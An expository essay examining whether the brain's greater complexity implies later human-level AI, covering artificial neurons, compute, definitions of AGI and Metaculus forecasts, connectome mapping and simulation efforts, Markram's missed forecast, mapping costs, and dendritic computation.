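# The complexity of biological intelligence and forecasts of human-level AI

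## The question and the terms it needs

The human brain is more complex than any artificial neural network, at least in most of the ways researchers have measured. Some people conclude from this that human-level AI must be further off than forecasters say. Human-level AI means AI that does every human cognitive task at least as well as people do. A timeline is a forecast of when such AI, or a stated step towards it, will arrive. Writers usually compress this argument. ITPro's *The human brain is far more complex than AI researchers imagine*, for example, doubts that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close while complaining of a "grossly oversimplified view" of the brain.

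Spelled out, the argument makes four claims:

1. The brain is far more complex than AI systems are.
2. Intelligence needs that complexity.
3. Engineers must therefore reproduce the complexity, or find something else that is equally hard to find.
4. Forecasters have not allowed for this.

The conclusion depends on all four claims. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give about a 41% chance to all four being true. Even if one claim is false, human-level AI could still be far off for reasons that have nothing to do with brains.

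### How each claim can fail

The least disputed claim is that the brain is more complex than an artificial neural network. The Royal Society of Biology, in *AI versus the human brain*, describes the connections and activity of real neurons as far more complex than those of artificial ones. It is less clear what the comparison measures. Some people compare the number of synapses, the junctions between brain cells, with the number of a network's parameters, the adjustable numbers set by training, and expect machines to rival brains once the counts match. *Why Brains Beat AI*, a blog post whose author disclaims expertise in AI engineering, objects that this reduces the brain's biology to a single dimension. That seems right, but it means that anyone who calls the brain "far more complex" has to say in which respect, since some respects may matter much more than others. The evidence comes from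 maps of nervous systems and experiments on single neurons. The claim would fail, in the sense that matters for AI, if most of a neuron's detail amounted to a simple calculation.

Even if it does not, intelligence might not need the detail, much of which may serve to keep a cell alive or to let a brain grow from an embryo. *Why Brains Beat AI* claims only that complexity, the brain's constant rewiring of itself and social learning "may be necessary for AGI". Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, grants that the brain is complex but calls this "almost zero evidence" that transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) will be hard to build, because evolution tends to produce complicated designs even where a simple one would work nearly as well for human purposes. The most direct test is to give people and machines the same task.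 If a machine without dendrites can do it, the task does not require dendrites. Such tests cover only the tasks that somebody has tried, so a defender of the claim can always point to others. Research on consciousness matters here only if some cognitive task turns out to require experience.

Even if intelligence needs a certain kind of complexity, it does not follow by logic alone that engineers must reproduce it. *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, an outline by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, summarises an essay in which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen describes two routes to human-level AI. The first is to copy a brain, which he said takes more than a good scan because modellers must also know how the parts behave. Allen thought they knew little about this, and that each level of understanding reveals a more complicated level beneath it. The second is to build an equivalent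 from scratch, and he judged AI research to be far from that and unlikely to speed up. Allen wrote before deep learning's main successes, so his judgement of the second route is out of date.

AI developers now choose a network's general design and a training procedure, and the procedure finds the detailed settings. This doesn't quite fit either route. A trained network can be very complicated without anyone having worked out its details, so intelligence could require complexity that engineers don't have to design. Conversely, intelligence might rest on a simple recipe that takes a century to find. Estimates of the brain's computing power, arguments from evolution and engineering, and claimed proofs that human-level AI is impossible bear on how hard the search is.

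Finally, even if the brain is as complex and as hard to match as the argument requires, forecasters may already have taken this into account. Pushing their dates back on the same grounds would then count the difficulty twice. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, makes the best case that they have not. She traces AI's repeated cycles of confident prediction and disappointment partly to "our limited understanding of the nature and complexity of intelligence itself". Her history shows that earlier forecasters failed to account for this complexity. Judging whether current forecasters still do requires looking at what goes into their models, how their predecessors' dates turned out, and what experts now say in surveys.

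### Neurons and artificial networks

A neuron is a nerve cell. Its dendrites, the branches that spread out from the cell body, receive signals from other neurons at junctions called synapses. Typically the sending cell releases a small amount of a chemical, which opens channels in the receiving cell's membrane and so shifts the voltage across it. Some synapses push the voltage towards a threshold and others push it away. These shifts travel along the dendrites and combine, and the neuron sends a spike only if the total crosses the threshold. A spike is a brief electrical pulse that travels down a long fibre, the axon, to the neuron's synapses with other cells. Spikes from one neuron are all about the same size, so their frequency and timing carry the information.

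Synapses also change with use. In the simplest account, Hebb's rule, a synapse grows stronger when the cells on both sides of it are active together, so the same input has more effect the next time. Neuroscientists think that much of what an animal learns is stored in these changes.

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts reduced this picture to a logic device that either turns on or does not, and argued that networks of such devices could do simple calculations. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) treats their paper as the accidental foundation of AI. McCulloch and Pitts simplified on purpose, so the gap between real and artificial neurons is not a recent discovery.

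The modern artificial neuron is a short piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each input by a number, its weight, adds up the products, adds one further number, and passes the sum through a fixed rule:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is the number added to the weighted sum, and f is the rule. One common rule leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. With inputs of 1 and 0.5, weights of 0.8 and −0.4, and b at 0.1, the sum is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.1, so the output is 0.7. If the second weight is −2 instead, the sum is −0.1 and the output is zero. The weights represent the strengths of synapses, and the rule loosely represents the threshold. The formula leaves out the shape of the dendrites, the chemistry of the synapse and the timing of spikes.

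Engineers arrange these units in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. In a network that processes images, for example, the first layers may respond to edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Most leading models now use an arrangement called the transformer, in which a mechanism called attention determines how much each part of the input, such as a word in a sentence, affects the processing of the others.

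The weights and the b's are the network's parameters. They usually start as random numbers. During training, a program feeds the network an example and measures how far the output is from the right one. It then calculates which direction to move each parameter to shrink the error, moves each one slightly in that direction, and goes on to the next example. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the right output is whatever comes next in it.

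AI's vocabulary can mislead. Mitchell uses computer scientist Drew McDermott's phrase "wishful mnemonics" for names that credit a program with a human ability before anyone has shown that the program has it. Her examples include "neural" and "learning", and she thinks such words affect how even experts see their systems. Both are still standard terms, and in this field "learning" means only the adjustment of parameters to reduce an error.

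### FLOP, training and running

One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single piece of arithmetic on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does each second. FLOP measures an amount, like distance, while FLOP/s measures a rate, like speed, but they are easy to confuse because many people write "flops" for both. "Compute" is even less precise, since, as Bengio and colleagues point out, it can mean a rate of calculation or the chips that do the calculating.

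Training a system and running it require very different amounts of computation. Suppose a language model has a billion parameters. Producing one fragment of text takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or two billion FLOP, so running the model at ten fragments a second takes 20 billion FLOP/s. In training, each fragment takes about three times as much computation, because the program must also work backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change. If the training text has 20 billion fragments, the total, called the model's training compute, is 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A computer just fast enough to run the finished model at ten fragments a second would take about 190 years to train it.

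A figure in FLOP/s for a brain describes a computer that could match what the brain does, since the brain itself does no floating-point arithmetic. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) uses FLOP/s in this sense. Such a figure should be compared with the compute needed to run an AI system. To compare a brain with a training run, one has to multiply its FLOP/s by the number of seconds it spends learning. Even then the comparison is rough, because developers generally fix a model's parameters before they release it, whereas a brain's synapses keep changing while it works.

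### What counts as human-level AI

A forecast date means little without a description of the event, and forecasters describe many different events. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* reports no consensus among experts on what should qualify as AGI. In its survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts asks about "high-level machine intelligence", which can do every task without help, better and more cheaply than human workers. This standard is stricter than human-level AI, because a machine that equals people at everything but costs more to employ would not meet it. AI Impacts also asks about the full automation of labour, which applies a similar test to whole occupations.

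Two questions on Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, show how much the wording can matter. About 1,800 people have answered one and about 1,900 the other. In both, people forecast when a single system will pass four tests, including a Turing test, in which human judges converse with a hidden partner and try to tell whether it is a machine.

| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
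|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test at the level of the Loebner silver prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | 90% on average across exam questions from many subjects |
| Problem-solving | A score in the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam | 90% on interview-level programming problems, at the first attempt |
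| Action | Exploring all 24 rooms of an Atari game after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a detailed model car from written instructions, with robotic hardware |
| Median forecast in 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The gap is three years and two months. The two crowds may differ a little, but they use the same site at the same time, so most of the gap must come from the tests. The easier question was originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* (Metaculus). Its title is now *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), so a system that would once have counted as AGI would now count as a weak version. The harder question has changed too. The copy of its criteria in Manifold's prediction market *When will the first general AI system be devised* requires at least 75% in every exam subject as well as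 the 90% average. By March 2026, the text preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* required only the 90% average.

Neither question describes human-level AI. A system could pass all eight tests and still be unable to manage a project or run a laboratory, so the later date may come before human-level AI does. The date may also come after human-level AI, which concerns cognitive tasks and doesn't require the robotics needed for the model car. The blog post *Forecasting AGI* makes this second point and treats the Metaculus date as only a rough proxy for the arrival of AGI.

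A forecast of human-level AI concerns only intelligence, the ability to solve problems. Intelligence is distinct from sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pain or pleasure. IBM likewise treats consciousness and level of intelligence as separate properties.

### Forecasts that are too early or too late

A forecast is too early if its date passes before the event happens, and too late if the event happens first. If someone predicts that a machine will do a certain job within ten years and it takes forty, the forecast is thirty years too early. A forecast is neither while both its date and the event are still in the future.

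The more common terms "optimistic" and "underestimated" are ambiguous. Readers who look forward to human-level AI would call an early forecast optimistic, while readers who fear it would call a late one optimistic. Underestimating the difficulty leads a forecaster to predict a date that is too early, but underestimating the pace of research leads to one that is too late.

Many forecasts, including the two on Metaculus, give a median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A single miss is weak evidence against a median forecast, since half of all good ones should fall before the event and half after. A long run of misses in one direction is much stronger evidence. The argument from complexity implies such a run, because forecasters who overlook how hard the brain is to match should mostly give dates that are too early. Dates that proved too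 late would count against the argument, provided that the same definition is used to make the forecast and to judge it. If a forecaster names a year for "general AI" without defining it, that date may prove too late by the easier set of tests and too early by the harder one.

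## Maps and simulations of nervous systems

Counts of the brain's parts are the plainest evidence that it is more complex than any AI system. Neuroscientists have also mapped the complete wiring of a few small animals' nervous systems and tried to simulate them on computers. Their progress is directly relevant to copying a brain, the first of Paul Allen's two routes to human-level AI.

### Counting the parts

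Most scientists put the number of neurons in a human brain at 86 billion. The figure comes from a 2009 study by Suzana Herculano-Houzel's group, which dissolved the brains of four men aged 50 to 71 into an even suspension of cell nuclei, stained the nuclei from neurons, and counted them in small samples. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, objects that four brains cannot support so exact a number. He calculated that the four counts ranged from about 79 to 95 billion, so the true average for men could lie anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. The only other count he found, by Roberto Lent's group, covers five women aged 71 to 84 and suggests an average between 61 and 73 billion. Goriely could not explain the difference by brain weight, sex or age. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the usual figure, although his own group produced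 the lower count.

The dispute matters little for AI, because the extremes differ by less than a factor of two and the number of neurons is a poor guide to intelligence anyway. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, cite an estimate of 257 billion neurons for elephants, three times the human figure. *The uniqueness of the human brain* places only about 16 billion human neurons in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception, language and planning. It also lists three studies in which cortical neuron counts differed between people by 100% or more.

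Nobody has counted the synapses in a whole human brain, so researchers estimate the total by multiplying the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron. The result usually falls between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by one of Zanichelli's co-authors, implies 3,000 to 6,000 synapses per neuron, or 2.6 × 10¹⁴ to 5.2 × 10¹⁴ in total. *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves the product of neurons and synapses per neuron, because each synapse joins two neurons and would otherwise be counted twice. Halving is correct only if the figure per neuron includes both incoming and outgoing synapses, so totals calculated from the same data can differ by a factor of two if this isn't checked.

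In 2015, Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated how much information a synapse can store, using tissue from a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory. They looked for pairs of synapses that one axon had formed on the same dendrite. Both synapses in such a pair have received the same signals, so they ought to be equally strong. Because stronger synapses are larger, any difference in size within a pair shows how loosely the cell controls it. The differences were small, and Bartol's group concluded that synapses come in about 26 distinguishable sizes. That amounts to about 4.7 bits per synapse (log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7), where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A later analysis, which Mohammad Samavat, Bartol and colleagues published in 2024, gave 4.1 to 4.6 bits.

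At 4.7 bits each, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses could hold roughly 60 to 600 terabytes. An artificial network with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes. The brain's capacity on this measure is 30 to 300 times larger, which is a large but not astronomical gap. The brain's figure is also a kind of upper limit, because the brain may not use all 26 distinguishable synapse sizes.

Cell types are harder still to count. In 2023 Kimberly Siletti and colleagues published an atlas of the adult human brain in which they sorted more than three million cell nuclei by which genes were active. They found 461 broad clusters, which they divided into 3,313 finer ones. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* gives 11,691 cell types for the nervous system of a male fruit fly. The fly's count is higher because its researchers had a complete wiring diagram and could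 draw finer distinctions based on cells' shape and connections, not because its brain is more varied than a person's. By either standard, brains are far more varied than typical artificial networks, which, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, have only one type of neuron.

### How researchers make a connectome

A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a nervous system and the connections between them. To make one, researchers slice a preserved brain, photograph the slices, trace each cell from slice to slice, and correct the errors. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste et al., 2025) describes how the MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) project carried out the whole process for about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain.

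While the mouse watched video clips, the team used a microscope to record the activity of about 76,000 neurons in its visual areas. They then preserved the brain, and a machine cut the block into 27,972 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick, or a two-thousandth of the width of a human hair. Losing several slices in a row would have left a gap in every axon at that depth, so people watched the machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days. Five automated electron microscopes took about six months to photograph the slices, and the images filled two petabytes (two million gigabytes).

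Software stitched the images into whole slices, stacked the slices, and corrected for folds and cracks. Artificial neural networks then identified which points in neighbouring images belonged to the same cell, building up each cell's shape in three dimensions. Other programs detected 524 million synapses and assigned each one to the two cells it joins. In samples that people checked by hand, 96% of the detected synapses were real, and the software had found 89% of the real ones.

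Proofreading takes the most labour. The tracing software sometimes fuses two cells into one and sometimes breaks one cell into fragments, and people have to correct both kinds of error. By September 2024 the MICrONS data contained just over a million corrections, at least 164,000 of them automatic. Yet only 1,433 neurons had proofread axons, and some of those axons were still incomplete. An axon can need from 100 to 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader extending axons can make 400 to 600 edits a week. At 500 a week, one person would need between 320 and 3,200 years to proofread the axons of all 84,035 neurons that the team has separated from one another.

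### The maps so far

Biologists published the first connectome, that of the worm *C. elegans*, in 1986. The worm is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. Gerry Rubin, who was a graduate student at the laboratory that did the work, recalls in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that his colleagues first bought a giant computer to trace the neurons. After about two years they realised it was nowhere near powerful enough, so they printed the images and traced the cells by hand with coloured markers. Biologists now have about ten complete worm connectomes, from both sexes and five stages of development.

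A map of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly followed in 2024. Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, give round figures of 10⁵ neurons and 10⁸ synapses. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* gives the exact number of neurons as 139,255. Counts of connections vary widely depending on the method. Science News reports 54.5 million in *Scientists have traced all 54.5 million connections in a fruit fly's brain*, while *Network Statistics* gives 2.7 million because it treats all the synapses between two neurons as one connection and ignores pairs with very few synapses.

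The largest map of 2026 is also of a fly, and covers its brain and nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord. HHMI Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025) announced the map in October 2025, and the journal *Cell* published it in September 2026. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call it the largest brain map yet by number of neurons, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. International Business Times reports more than 300 million connections for the same fly, but Januszewski and Jain helped to make the map. Another team had already mapped a fly's brain together with its nerve cord, according to Scientific Frontline's *Complete Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped* (2026).

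Maps of mammalian brains cover only fragments. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration between Harvard and Google, maps the human one, a cubic millimetre of cortex from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy. Her surgeons had to remove healthy-looking cortex to reach diseased tissue underneath. The fragment contains about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses.

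| Nervous system | Year | Neurons | Part covered | State of proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 1986 | 302 | All | Traced by hand |
| Female fruit fly | 2024 | 139,255 | Whole brain | Complete |
| Male fruit fly | 2026 | over 166,000 | Brain and nerve cord | Complete |
| Mouse | 2025 | about 84,000 | 0.2% of the brain | 1,433 neurons with proofread axons |
| Human | 2024 | about 16,000 | 0.00007% of the brain | 104 neurons |

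Moving from a map of the worm to a map of the fly took 38 years and multiplied the number of neurons by about 460. A whole mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons, would require another increase of roughly the same size, and a human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. The larval zebrafish is an intermediate target, small enough for current methods. Several teams have imaged whole zebrafish brains, and proofreading is under way. For the mouse, the next target is a block of 10 cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of the brain.

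The finished maps have already led to some biological findings. According to MRC LMB's *Whole brain connectome of fruit fly is most complex brain ever mapped*, about 0.5% of neurons in the fly mapped in 2024 had wiring defects left over from development. The fly evidently functioned despite them, which suggests that a working copy would not have to be perfect. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* traces the differences in behaviour between the sexes to a small portion of neurons. This is consistent with the figures in IlSoftware.it, where 262 cell types occur in only one sex and another 114 differ in their connections, together about 3% of the total. Bae and colleagues report that neurons in the mouse's visual cortex tend to connect to others that respond to similar things, even across different layers and areas. In the human fragment, Shapson-Coe and colleagues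 found that a neuron has thousands of weak connections and, very rarely, a powerful one in which a single axon forms up to 50 synapses.

In 1979 Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, wrote that it was no use asking for the impossible, such as an exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons. Bae and colleagues, who quote him at the start of their paper, have not quite achieved this, because most of the axons in their wiring diagram still need proofreading and they recorded only some of the neurons. But they have come close enough that Crick's "impossible" now looks like a poor forecast.

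### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Even a perfect connectome would list only which neurons connect to which, and where. Brains contain a good deal else.

About half of the brain's cells are not neurons. Most of these are glial cells, which feed and insulate neurons, clear away used chemicals and influence how synapses work. *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel, 2016) reviewed 150 years of counting and put the ratio of glia to neurons below one to one, much lower than the ten to one that textbooks used to give. The ratio varies by region. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* reports about 32,000 glia and 16,000 neurons in the human cortex fragment. The images show glial cells, and software can trace their shapes, but a list of connections between neurons leaves out what glia do.

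Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine, that change how whole populations of neurons respond rather than passing a signal from one cell to the next. There are hundreds of them, and the same circuit can behave differently depending on which are present. Electron microscope images show almost nothing about neuromodulators. They also show little about which chemical a synapse releases, which receptors bind it, or which channels are in a cell's membrane, although these determine how strong the synapse is and how readily the neuron fires. Sensors can track a few neuromodulators in living animals, but Zanichelli and colleagues say they cover only a small fraction of them.

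Signalling also goes on inside each cell. A signal at a synapse can set off chains of chemical reactions, and some of these switch genes on or off and alter the synapse for hours or years. Researchers have to preserve and slice a brain to map it, so a connectome captures one moment and does not directly show the rules by which the connections change. Researchers also record from individual cells to study how much calculation a single neuron does between its inputs and its output.

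Nobody knows which of these details a faithful copy of a brain requires. Zanichelli and colleagues call this a central unresolved question, which researchers can settle only by building models with and without each detail and testing which ones fail.

### Running a nervous system on a computer

Such experiments have begun. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs by any means, from a brain emulation, which matches them by reproducing the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of detail. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary may imitate the writer's style very well, but will probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention. An emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the memory or report that it couldn't. Most neuroscientists use "simulation" for any program that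 calculates the activity of modelled neurons, and the word has that wider sense from here on.

Nobody has yet emulated the worm, forty years after its connectome was published. The best programs simulate its neurons, body and environment, and reproduce particular behaviours. Any laptop could handle 302 neurons, but the connectome does not give the strength of each synapse or the way each neuron responds to its inputs, so modellers must infer them from recordings of living worms. Those recordings cover only about half the neurons at once. Even complete recordings might not be enough, because many different settings of a model can produce the same activity. To tell these settings apart, researchers need to switch individual neurons on or off and record how the others respond. Proposals to do this systematically for the whole worm are recent.

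This supports Allen's view that a map is not enough without knowledge of how the parts behave. It is weaker evidence that the worm is intractable, because slow progress by a small field is little guide to what a large, well-funded effort could do. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, for any species.

Simulations of the fruit fly have worked better than the worm's history would suggest. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model of the whole fly brain from the connectome. Its crude artificial neurons computed their firing rates from their inputs, the strength of their connections, and whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory. The researchers simulated the taste of sugar by activating the neurons that detect it, then let the activity spread. Asimov Press reports that the resulting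 patterns matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and that the model correctly predicted the circuits behind feeding and grooming, which the group checked in living flies.

The wiring and a very simple model of the neuron accounted for most of these two behaviours, without neuromodulators, glia or the chemistry inside cells. This is evidence against the idea that brains always depend on all of their detail. But feeding and grooming are close to reflexes. Flies also learn, court and find their way home, and no model built from the connectome has yet reproduced these behaviours with the same simple parts.

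Days after the release of the male fly's connectome in 2026, a hobbyist developer, Alex Wormuth, connected a simulation of it to the video game DOOM. The program turns the brightness and colour of the game's picture into signals for the simulated visual neurons, and the activity of certain other neurons into moving, turning and shooting. IlSoftware.it warns against seeing this as a digital fly that plays DOOM, because the developer chose which neurons would control which command.

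For mammals, modellers have more computing power than data. In November 2025 a team led by Tadashi Yamazaki, of Japan's University of Electro-Communications, and Anton Arkhipov, of the Allen Institute in Seattle, presented a simulation of an entire mouse cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The simulation has about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Its neurons are more realistic than the Berkeley fly's, since the program treats each neuron's branches as separate compartments. A second of activity takes roughly half a minute to calculate. Nobody has mapped the connections in a whole mouse cortex, so the team generated them from statistics about which kinds of cell tend to connect. The simulation shows that a supercomputer can handle this many detailed neurons. It doesn't reproduce any mouse's mind, and Arkhipov, one of Zanichelli's co-authors, has not claimed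 that it does.

Researchers at Fudan University in China had already run a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, in 2024. It used 14,000 graphics processors and simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120th of normal speed. The researchers took the wiring from an MRI scan of one team member's brain, but MRI is far too coarse to show single cells or synapses. They also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, between a tenth and a fifth of the real number. The result is useful mainly as a test of computers. It also shows that having as many neurons as a person is not enough to make a machine intelligent, since the model could not hold a conversation.

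### Markram's ten years

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, made the best-known forecast about simulated brains. In 2005 he founded the Blue Brain Project, which used an IBM supercomputer to build detailed models of rat cortex. At the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford in July 2009, he said that his team could build a human brain within ten years. He added that if they succeeded, they would send a hologram to talk to the audience.

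In 2013 the European Commission chose Markram's Human Brain Project as one of two flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. The following year hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its management and narrow scientific aims. An independent mediator largely agreed with them, and in 2015 the project removed him from its leadership and turned towards brain atlases, databases and computing tools for other researchers. That same year the Blue Brain team published its simulation of about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. The simulation had some 31,000 neurons, or one for every 2.8 million in a human brain.

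The ten years Markram had forecast ended in 2019 with no simulated human brain. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023, after spending roughly €600 million, and Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024. Both produced useful data and software, but his forecast was too early, and its error grows each year that passes without such a simulation.

Markram's mistake fits the argument from complexity rather well. He lacked the wiring and the measurements of how each part behaves, and he seems to have thought that his team could infer most of this from general rules about rat cortex. Computing power did not hold him up for long, since the Fudan group ran a model with 86 billion neurons only five years after his deadline. But he was forecasting a copy of a brain, and his failure is evidence about how hard brains are to copy. The hologram's real task was conversation, and within a few years of his date,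 developers with no map of anyone's brain had built machines that could hold one.

### What a mouse connectome would cost

The most informative forecasts about copying brains concern the mouse, the first mammal whose brain researchers could realistically map in full. According to Asimov Press, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes running continuously for about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project would take up to 17 years.

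The Asimov essay now puts the figures at about $100 million and five years. Its author says he found brain emulation absurd when he first saw projections like Wellcome's, and changed his mind because of three advances:

- Expansion microscopy swells brain tissue to as much as twenty times its normal size with an absorbent polymer, so that ordinary light microscopes can pick out connections that used to need electron microscopes.
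- Protein barcodes, a method from the non-profit E11 Bio, make each neuron glow in its own colour, so that software can match up the broken pieces of a cell.
- PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google Research, traces and proofreads about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour.

The estimated cost of mapping a mouse brain has fallen from at least $7.2 billion to $100 million in about two years, but nobody has yet mapped one at the lower price. The new estimate works out at about $1.40 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues put the actual cost per neuron at $16,500 in today's money for the first worm connectome and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. The cost has therefore fallen by a factor of 165 since the 1980s and would have to fall by another factor of 70 to reach that figure. Speed is also a problem. At PATHFINDER's rate, a cubic millimetre takes about 15,000 hours and a whole mouse brain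 about 7.4 million, so the project would need some 170 such systems running day and night to finish in five years.

Zanichelli and colleagues are more cautious about whole brains. They say that better AI has cut the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging, which makes complete maps of a cubic millimetre affordable. If the saving holds at a larger scale, it would remove most of the cost Wellcome estimated. In September 2026 Januszewski and Jain, who work on these tools at Google, still wrote that checking and labelling a fly's neurons takes years of human effort. Their next steps are a proofread map of a zebrafish brain and a map of part of a mouse brain.

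A connectome of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion at $100 per neuron, and about $120 billion even at $1.40. The images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes), although compression can shrink such data by up to 128 times. Januszewski and Jain say that modelling the human brain's 86 billion neurons is out of reach for now.

### Copying a brain and building human-level AI

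A connectome of one mouse seems plausible within a decade or so, if someone pays for it. An emulation of a human brain is much further off. It needs a map more than a thousand times larger, as well as measurements of how the neurons behave, which are harder to get. Researchers can slice and photograph dead tissue at any pace, but they have to record from a living brain without damaging it. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They hope instead to learn from worms, flies and fish how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure, then apply those rules to larger brains. The Asimov Press essay, which is enthusiastic about the project, suggests that emulations of flies or fish could arrive within years and that a human one is likely within the next few decades. Neuroscientists surveyed on the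 question also tend to give estimates in decades.

This would be a forecast of human-level AI only if copying a brain were the only way to build it. Much of the work in connectomics is specific to copying. Images of a human brain would take up at least three million times as much space as all the information that, on Bartol's estimate, its synapses could hold, and most of the effort goes into extracting that information from the images. A developer who trains a network never has to do this. Training has its own difficulties, but the slow progress of connectomics is very weak evidence about them.

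So far, brain mapping has mostly depended on progress in computing and AI, rather than the reverse. The 1970s attempt to trace the worm's nervous system by computer failed because computers were too weak, and the fly and mouse maps became possible once artificial neural networks could trace cells. Better AI is also the main reason the estimated cost of mapping a mouse brain has fallen. If human-level AI arrives before a human connectome, it may well make one affordable.

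Brain emulation puts a rough upper limit on how long human-level AI could take. Even if every other approach fails, a sufficiently faithful copy of a human brain should eventually do whatever a human brain does, provided that funding continues. The evidence from maps and simulations suggests that such a copy is decades away, but human-level AI could arrive sooner by another route.

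## Experiments on how much a single neuron computes

The Berkeley simulation of the fly brain predicted some real behaviour with neurons that did little more than add up their inputs. Neurons in the mammalian cortex do more, and researchers have spent over twenty years trying to measure how much more. If a neuron does about as much as one artificial unit, a brain resembles a very large artificial network, but if it does as much as a thousand units, counting neurons misses most of the brain's computation.

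### Neurons that do more than add

In the classic simple model, called integrate-and-fire, a neuron keeps a running total of its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The effect of each incoming spike fades within tens of milliseconds, and a synapse's position on the dendrites makes no difference.

In real cortical neurons, the location of active synapses makes a large difference, mainly because of the NMDA receptor, a protein found at many excitatory synapses. It passes much current only when the sending cell has released neurotransmitter and the voltage at that spot on the dendrite is already high. An active synapse therefore has more effect when nearby synapses are active too. If enough synapses on a branch are active together, the branch produces a large, slow surge called an NMDA spike. Forty active synapses may set off this surge if they are on one branch, but have only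 a modest effect if they are scattered over the neuron.

In 2003, Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel showed that a small two-layer network could predict the firing rate of a detailed computer model of a neuron from the hippocampus. In this network, each thin branch of the neuron adds up its inputs and passes the sum through an S-shaped function. The cell body then adds up the branches' outputs and applies a threshold. On this account, one neuron is equivalent to several dozen artificial units.

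Some dendrites may also compute exclusive-or, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. A single unit that adds up its inputs and applies a threshold cannot compute this function.

| Input X | Input Y | Exclusive-or | What a single unit would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | A threshold of zero or more |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | A weight for X above the threshold |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | A weight for Y above the threshold |
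| 1 | 1 | 0 | Two weights that add up to no more than the threshold |

No pair of weights meets all four conditions. If both weights exceed a threshold of zero or more, their sum must exceed it too, which violates the condition in the last row. A network solves this problem with an extra layer. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and an output unit subtracts the second signal from the first.

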